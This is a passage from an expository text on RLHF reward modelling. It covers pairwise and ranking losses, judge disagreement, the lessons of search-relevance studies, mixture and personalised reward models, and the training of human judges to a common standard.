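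Developers seldom choose pairs at random. They sample responses from a policy, so common kinds of response appear in more comparisons, and the mix shifts when the policy changes. Some developers pair the best response with the worst, and others drop close pairs. Fang and colleagues point out that statistical analyses often treat the results as independent once the pairs are fixed, which assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the items' strengths. A developer who uses a reward model to select pairs breaks that assumption deliberately.

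Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on artificial data with 16 items. They trained the same kind of model on two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores. The first set fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second was altered so that it did not. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the first set and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, it was 2.8 and 6.6. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the second set's larger remaining error came mainly from the formula rather than a shortage of data.

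They also give a condition, using another sense of "independence", under which the Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences exactly. For a given prompt, one process must produce the preferred responses and a separate process the rejected ones. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. If the first process produces an answer 60% of the time and the second produces it 20% of the time, its score is log 3, or about 1.1.

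The condition fails when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two then share most of their text. The tidied sentence in an earlier example was such an edit. Pukdee and colleagues treat this kind of editing as a warning sign. It doesn't prove the model wrong, since preferences can fit the Bradley-Terry formula even if the winners and losers did not come from separate processes.

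The choice of pairs also affects how quickly a reward model learns. One important factor is what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which is high when any two candidate scoring functions that differ meaningfully on the test responses also differ detectably on the training pairs. In their artificial tests, rejected responses that were too easy or too hard to beat led to low connectivity and poor accuracy.

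For a test on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge:

| Training data | Typical gap between scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

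Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both wide gaps and good connectivity, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of other differences. UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF both focus on safety, so a mismatch of subject could explain much of their disadvantage.

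### Losses for whole rankings

If the judge produced a ranking, a developer can train on the ranking itself. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, numbered from first place to last, the probability of the ranking is

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r_l}}$$

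The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the remaining responses. For two responses, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. For nine, its loss has eight terms, one for each choice, instead of 36 terms, one for each pair.

Suppose responses A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 4/7 and then B with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.381. Treating the three pairs as independent gives 4/6 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 0.356. The pairwise result is lower because it assigns a total probability of 0.178 to the two possible cycles, which no ranking can contain.

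Search researchers developed losses over whole lists soon after RankNet. Cao, Qin and colleagues objected in *Learning to Rank* that pairwise methods ignore the fact that ranking is a prediction about a list. Their method, ListNet, turns both the grades and the ranker's scores into probabilities for every possible order, and training brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. Liu notes that the full version is impractical because the number of orders grows so fast with the length of the list. Another version reduces the computation by using only the top few places. A later method, ListMLE, calculates the probability of only the correct order, but it needs a complete ranking without ties.

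The Plackett-Luce loss stops a single ranking from counting as 36 separate verdicts, but it depends on Luce's axiom, so it still goes wrong when a group contains near copies of a response. It also can't remove a judge's habits, such as a preference for long answers, which may affect all eight choices in the ranking. It doesn't deal with duplicate search results either, because a ranker trained on whole lists usually still scores each page alone and gives two copies of a page the same score.

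### Counting prompts and judges instead of pairs

Correlated pairs also make test results look more precise than they are. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts with nine ranked responses each, which makes 36,000 pairs, and a reward model gets 70% of them right. The margin of error depends on what the developer treats as separate evidence:

| Assumption | Equivalent number of separate pairs | Margin of error (95%) |
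|---|---|---|
| All pairs are independent | 36,000 | ±0.5 points |
| Pairs from one prompt have a correlation of 0.1 | 8,000 | ±1.0 points |
| Pairs from one judge have a correlation of 0.01, with 40 judges and 900 pairs each | 3,604 | ±1.5 points |

The correlation within a judge's work is ten times smaller in this example, but it reduces the effective sample size more because each judge contributes so many pairs. Adding more pairs from the same 40 judges would barely help, and even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 4,000 independent pairs.

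One way to estimate the effect of these correlations is to draw 1,000 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keep all the pairs that belong to each one, and recalculate the accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how much the accuracy varies with the choice of prompts. Drawing judges in the same way shows how much it varies with the choice of judges, but 40 judges give only a rough estimate, and the dataset must record who judged each pair.

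## Treating judges as interchangeable

A reward model's formula has no variable for the judge, and the usual training example doesn't record who judged it, so a retired teacher's choices and a student's are added into the same loss and nobody can separate them afterwards. When the two disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability somewhere between their answers.

### One true utility and many biased judges

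Sun and colleagues worked out what has to be true of judges for the Bradley-Terry model to describe their choices. In their derivation, every response has one true utility, $r$, which is the same for everybody. Judge $J$ perceives that utility plus a personal bias, $b$, and picks response 1 whenever

$$r(x,y_1)+b(x,y_1,J)>r(x,y_2)+b(x,y_2,J)$$

The judge never hesitates or slips. Chance comes in only because the developer draws a judge at random from a population with different biases. If the difference between a judge's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, then the share of judges who pick response 1 is

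$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. With a gap of 0.405 points, for example, a judge picks the lower-scoring response only if the biases favour it by more than 0.405. That is true of 40% of the logistic distribution, so the other 60% of judges pick the higher-scoring response.

With three responses, the bias differences can't all be independent and logistic, because the difference between the first and the third must equal the sum of the other two, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each response its own independent bias from a Gumbel distribution, with the same spread everywhere. If the bias differences follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different curve.

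The biases in this derivation are unlike ordinary tastes because a judge's bias towards one warm answer is independent of the same judge's bias towards the next. Someone who has picked the warmer response ten times running is therefore no more likely than anyone else to pick it the eleventh time. The spread of biases is also the same for every response, so a joke about religion divides people no more than a recipe for pancakes does. The word "bias" suggests that the 40% are mistaken, though the mathematics would work just as well if they simply wanted a different answer.

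Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows from the opposite assumption, that the scores are fixed and the outcome of each comparison is random. This assumption is closer to how *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* treats people.

### One answer in ten at random

The 2017 team's allowance for careless answers changes the predicted probability to

$$P=0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05$$

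where $d$ is the gap in reward.

The allowance limits the effect of a mistaken keypress. Suppose the model scores A 5 points above B and a judge picks B. Under the plain logistic formula, the slope of the loss is 0.99, so training pulls the scores together almost as strongly as it can. With the allowance, the slope is 0.11. The allowance makes sense for clips of simulated robots, where a judge who picks the robot that fell over has probably pressed the wrong key.

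With responses, the same arithmetic can treat a minority's preference as error. If 5% of judges always choose B because they dislike A's cheerful tone, the plain formula fits a gap of 2.94 points. The allowance for 5% of answers going the wrong way counts all these dissenters as slips, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it would be if nobody had objected. With 10% dissenters, the allowance raises the fitted gap from 2.20 to 2.83.

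### A divided public and an uncertain one

If 60% of judges firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ higher than B's. The same is true if every judge leans slightly towards A and would choose it six times in ten. Collecting more comparisons without recording who made them would not distinguish the two cases, because both groups choose A 60% of the time.

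| | 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | Every judge chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that go to A | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Two different judges agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same judge gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |

Two judges also agree at the same rate in both cases. Both choose A 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both choose B 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they agree 52% of the time. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the same person again, after they have had time to forget their first answer.

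If judges disagree because they are uncertain, A and B are probably about equally good, and sending either does little harm. Better instructions or more expert judges might settle which is better. If they disagree because the public is divided, more expertise won't settle it, and it is more useful for the developer to find out which kind of user is asking.

Reinforcement learning makes the difference matter more. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes A 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A 98% of the time. The 40% who wanted B then almost never get it. Without any KL penalty, the policy always writes the highest-scoring response and minority preferences disappear from its output, which Raheja and Pochhi call "preference collapse."

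### Why search engines could pool their judges

Search judges, by contrast, are asked to predict what a typical user would want. Google's raters are supposed to represent the user, and the judges in the experiment by Carterette and colleagues had guidelines about the likely intent of each query. A judge who hates football can still recognise a good page of football results. Such predictions can be right or wrong regardless of the judge's own tastes, so it is fair to count some of the disagreement between judges as error.

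Search judges disagree a good deal about which documents are relevant. The best-known study of this, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), examined whether the disagreement affects the comparison of search systems. For each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC evaluation, one main judge and two others independently marked documents as relevant or not. According to NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC, 14 judges took part in all. Voorhees could then pick any of the three judges for each topic, score all the competing systems with the resulting set of judgments, and see whether the ranking of the systems changed.

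Changing the judges hardly changed the ranking of systems. NIST reports a mean correlation of 0.938 between the rankings on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0.938 means that about 97% of pairs are in the same order. The result also held for other sets of queries, other evaluation measures, and group judgments in place of individual ones.

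Changing judges rarely changes the ranking of systems, mostly because scores are averaged over many topics. If a change of judge moves a system's score on one topic by about 0.1, up or down at random, the average over 48 topics moves by only about 0.014. Two systems whose averages are 0.05 apart will therefore rarely change places.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a newer collection with short passages and four grades of relevance. Eight academics who work on search each regraded about 1,125 query-passage pairs, with two academics for each query. They agreed much less than the judges in the older work. Agreement is usually measured by overlap, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. The overlap was 0.15, compared with the 0.36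 that Parry and colleagues list for Voorhees. At 0.36, two judges who each mark 100 documents as relevant have only about 53 in common. Yet the rankings of systems had a correlation of 0.897, slightly above the 0.890 listed for Voorhees.

The overall order was stable, but some systems fell a long way under the new judgments. Commercial language models, and rankers trained to imitate them, changed position the most. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same official judgments have fitted some rankers to the original judges' opinions. They also scored their own judges as if they were search systems, and concluded that a reasonable upper limit on this collection is an NDCG of about 0.81 for the top ten results. The best rankers already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A ranker that scored much higher would be matching the official judge better than another competent person can,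 which suggests that it has learned that judge's preferences.

Whether judges are interchangeable also depends on who they are. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared "gold" judges, who were task experts and had written the search topics, with "silver" judges, who were task experts but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges, who were neither. Agreement between the three groups was low. It concludes that bronze judges may be able to replace the others, with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable.

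Voorhees showed that differences between judges cancel out when researchers average over many topics to compare finished systems, but this gives little reassurance about reward models. A policy answers one prompt at a time, and a good average does not help a user who gets the wrong kind of answer. Averaging also works only if the judges' tastes are unrelated to the differences between the systems. If one policy writes long answers and another writes short ones, replacing patient judges with impatient ones favors the short answers on every prompt, and averaging does not remove that effect.

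Queries with several intents were a weak point in search too. The topics that Voorhees used came with a narrative, about 65 words long on average, that explained what the searcher wanted, so judges knew which kind of jaguar was meant before they started. The queries in the newer collection have no narratives. Guidelines can get judges to agree on the most likely meaning, but their judgments then misrepresent the users, because every judge marks down pages about the animal and the data leaves out the 40 people in 100 who wanted them.

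### How often judges of responses agree

The InstructGPT team reported that the judges who supplied its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who supplied none of it agreed about 77% of the time. These judges worked for one company under one set of instructions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often members of the general public would agree.

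Very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same agreement rate. Two judges would agree 73% of the time if every pair split the judges 84 to 16, or if judges were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single judge's choice 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A higher rate on held-out data would suggest, as with the search rankers, that the model had learned the habits of particular judges.

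To separate error from lasting differences in taste, a developer has to compare how often two judges agree and how often one judge gives the same answer twice. Suppose 60% of judges firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B, and all of them choose the other option by mistake 5% of the time. Two different judges then agree 52% of the time, but the same judge gives the same answer twice 90% of the time. The web judges disagreed with each other on about a quarter of their choices, but each judge's own choices almost never formed a cycle, which is indirect evidence of lasting differences in taste.

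When a judge gives the same answer twice, the agreement may reflect a habit rather than a preference. Swapping the two responses will expose a judge who always favours the one on the left, but a judge who always favours the longer one will still look consistent. People also tire and let earlier items influence later ones. A fair test repeats the pair on another day with the positions reversed, and includes some pairs in which the shorter answer is plainly better.

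### What pooling computes

Scores fitted to pooled choices can still be interpreted when judges differ. If every pair appears equally often, the scores rank the responses by total wins, as in the earlier example with five people and three colours. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Ordering options by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues linked this rule to reward models in 2023. They studied "hidden context", anything that influenced a choice but is missing from the data. The judge's identity is the most obvious example.

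The Borda count tends to favour compromises. Suppose one judge likes iced coffee and another likes it hot, and each compares all possible pairs of five cups:

| Coffee | Wins with the judge who likes it iced | Wins with the judge who likes it hot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-frozen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Iced | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Lukewarm | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hot | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Scalding | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Lukewarm coffee gets the highest score although it is nobody's favourite. It ties with iced and hot coffee, but comes first because both judges prefer it to the half-frozen and scalding cups. Without those two cups, which neither judge would order, the other three would tie. Lukewarm coffee might be a fair choice if the café could make only one pot, but it makes no sense if each customer gets a separate cup, just as each chatbot user gets a separate response.

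*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with two simulated coffee drinkers. One supplied 40% of the judgments and liked cold coffee, and the other supplied 60% and liked it hot. The researchers trained a model on the pooled choices without recording who had made them, and it learned to serve lukewarm coffee to both.

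They then repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on short sentences (up to 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and another on long ones (30 to 50 tokens), and used the two models as simulated judges for 32,768 pairs of texts. A coin toss decided which model judged each pair. The policy trained on these choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either judge model did. When a single simulated judge preferred both short and long sentences to medium ones, the policy learned to write both kinds. The standard loss could therefore represent a preference for two different lengths when one judge held it, but not when each length was preferred by a different judge.

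The simulated judges were simpler than real people, and their preferences were about as opposed as they could be. Real judges share many preferences, such as preferring correct answers to incorrect ones. The lukewarm effect should appear mainly where judges disagree strongly and a middle option exists. There may be no middle option between discussing a religious question from inside the faith and discussing it from outside.

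### Groups that pairs from strangers cannot reveal

It would be convenient if an algorithm could find the groups by itself. Two small populations show why this is hard. In each, half the judges hold one ranking of three responses and half hold another:

| | Ranking of one half | Ranking of the other half | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
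| Second population | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is everyone's second choice in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would want a different response in each case. But pairwise choices from unknown judges look the same for both populations, however many are collected. Asking each judge to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations, and so would having two choices known to come from the same person. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second.

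Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of judge, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. How far this applies depends on what else the developer assumes. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without knowing who had judged which pair, using a model that matched how the simulated judges chose. The same approach failed with sentences, and Dumoulin and colleagues call the problem open, especially when judges' identities are missing.

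Counting unknowns shows roughly how much data a group model needs. Among $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own probability. One Bradley-Terry model has $n-1$ free scores, while a model of two groups with separate scores has $2n-1$ unknowns, including one for the size of the groups. Three responses give only three probabilities for five unknowns, and the data could in principle be enough only from five responses, which give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Most reward-model datasets have two responses to a prompt, so groups can be detected only across prompts, through a taste that affects many answers in the same way.

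Adding an anonymous number for each judge to the dataset would be an easy remedy. The numbers don't reveal anyone's name, though people might still learn something about a judge from a long enough record of their choices.

### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In a simple version, the model puts out an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the predicted probability is

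$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's counterpart of the logistic curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every response.

In the data, a response with a large spread has a win rate that depends little on its opponent. For example, an ordinary response and a divisive one might both have an average of 0, with spreads of 1 and 3. Against an opponent with an average of −1 and a spread of 1, the ordinary response wins 76% of the time and the divisive one 62%. If the opponent's average is +1 instead, they win 24% and 38%. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate could subtract a penalty for spread from the average before training the policy.

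The spread in judges' choices doesn't show why they differ. A proof that judges can't follow will win about half its comparisons against any other response, because the judges are guessing. A developer can use the distribution to decide which responses to examine more closely, but must ask the same judges again to learn whether a 60/40 split on a particular pair reflects disagreement between judges or inconsistency in each judge's choices.

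### Scores for groups and for single users

A mixture model gives each group its own scores. Fang and colleagues write the probability as

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_{h}\omega_h\,\sigma\big(r_i^{(h)}-r_j^{(h)}\big)$$

where $\omega_h$ is the share of judges in group $h$ and $r_i^{(h)}$ is that group's score for response $i$. A divided public now looks different from an uncertain one inside the model. With 60% of judges in a group that puts A 4 points ahead and 40% in a group that puts B 4 points ahead, A wins 59.6% of comparisons, but neither group has a gap anywhere near 0.405.

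Expectation-maximisation can fit such a model by alternating between estimating which group each judge belongs to and updating each group's scores. Suppose 60% of judges belong to a group that picks the warmer response 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks it 30% of the time. A judge who picks the warmer response in a single comparison belongs to the first group with probability 0.80. If the judge picks it in four of five comparisons, the probability is 0.96. Five choices from the same judge are enough here because the groups differ so much. Groups that differ on only one topic in fifty would take far longer to find. Fang and colleagues (September 2026) call mixtures appealing in practice but "notoriously difficult to analyze".

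A personalised reward model also takes the user as an input, so the score becomes $r(x,y,u)$. The input $u$ might be a list of numbers learned from that person's earlier choices, or a stated preference such as "keep it short". For the user who is panicking about a presentation, $u$ could supply the fact the prompt left out. A new user has no history, so the model has to start from average preferences, or those of a group, and adjust.

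Fang and colleagues say that information about the judges can be valuable, but they leave it out of most of their survey because many of the statistical foundations for using it remain unsettled. It is also unclear how far a model should adapt to each person's taste, which is a good reason to shorten an answer but a poor reason to change the recommended dose of a medicine. One option is to use a single score for safety and accuracy and personal scores for tone and length, though somebody has to decide which qualities should be personal.

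### Choosing how to combine the groups

Sometimes one answer has to serve everyone, for example when a company publishes a help page or has no information about the user. The developer can then state a rule for combining the groups in place of the one that the loss happens to apply. Suppose two groups, with 60% and 40% of users, would rate three responses like this:

| | Group of 60% | Group of 40% | Average over all users | Lower of the two ratings |
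|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 7 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Response B | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Response C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Majority vote and the Borda count both select A. B has the highest average because the smaller group cares much more about the outcome. C is best for whichever group is worse off. Each rule has merit, and choosing between them is a decision about fairness that more data cannot settle.

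Taking the average or the minimum of the two groups' ratings requires that a rating mean the same thing in both groups, and pairwise comparisons don't provide such ratings. A group whose ratings range from 2 to 10 might feel no more strongly than one whose ratings stay between 5 and 7. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with ratings. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can use only rules based on wins and rankings, unless the judges also record how much each choice matters to them.

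### Training judges to one standard

A developer may want judges to apply a shared standard rather than report their own tastes. A company that runs a medical assistant can write down what a good answer is, train its judges to apply that document, and treat any departure from it as a mistake. The company is then trying to make its judges interchangeable instead of assuming that they already are. Search companies have worked this way for years, and the people who judged robots for Christiano and colleagues also worked from a description of the task, one or two sentences long. For a four-legged robot, the description told them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The robot learned better from their choices than from those of a program that compared the true rewards, apparently because of that instruction.

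In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far people can learn to choose the way a preference model assumes. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Everyone learned these rules first, so they all had the same idea of what was valuable.

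There are still two reasonable ways to compare paths. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On one path it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On the other it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first path has the better sum of rewards. But the best possible finish brings the first path to 41 points and the second to 45, so the first has a "regret" of 4, the amount by which it falls short of the best play. The researchers tried to move people towards one or the other way of choosing:

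| What the researchers changed | Intended basis for choosing | People with and without the change | Did choices fit the intended basis better? | Did the program learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure for each path | Sum of rewards | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the relevant figure for each path | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the figure | Sum of rewards | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
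| Taught people to work out the figure | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested in another | Sum of rewards | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested in another | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Sum of rewards | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

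The rewording was small. The neutral question asked which path people preferred, and the alternatives asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a further version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a question meant to make people choose on one basis shifted them significantly towards another. The researchers suspect that the failure in the sixth row happened because learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement because the untrained group already chose largely by regret.

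The groups were small, the last column comes from comparing curves by eye, and the tasks were very different from judging a chatbot's answers. But the results are evidence that instruction can make judges more alike, and that the wording of a question influences judges even when the developer pays no attention to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other work in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them. Judges also had wide discretion in applying written principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often applied them differently.

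Everyone in the experiment had the same rewards to work from, so the training could only change how people expressed those rewards. Two judges of a real chatbot may disagree about whether an assistant should volunteer moral advice, and a guideline that forbids it will make their choices agree without changing what they or the users think. Agreement among trained judges therefore measures how clear the standard is and how well they learned it. To find out whether the standard suits users, the developer has to ask some of them to choose without the guidelines, and record who chose what.
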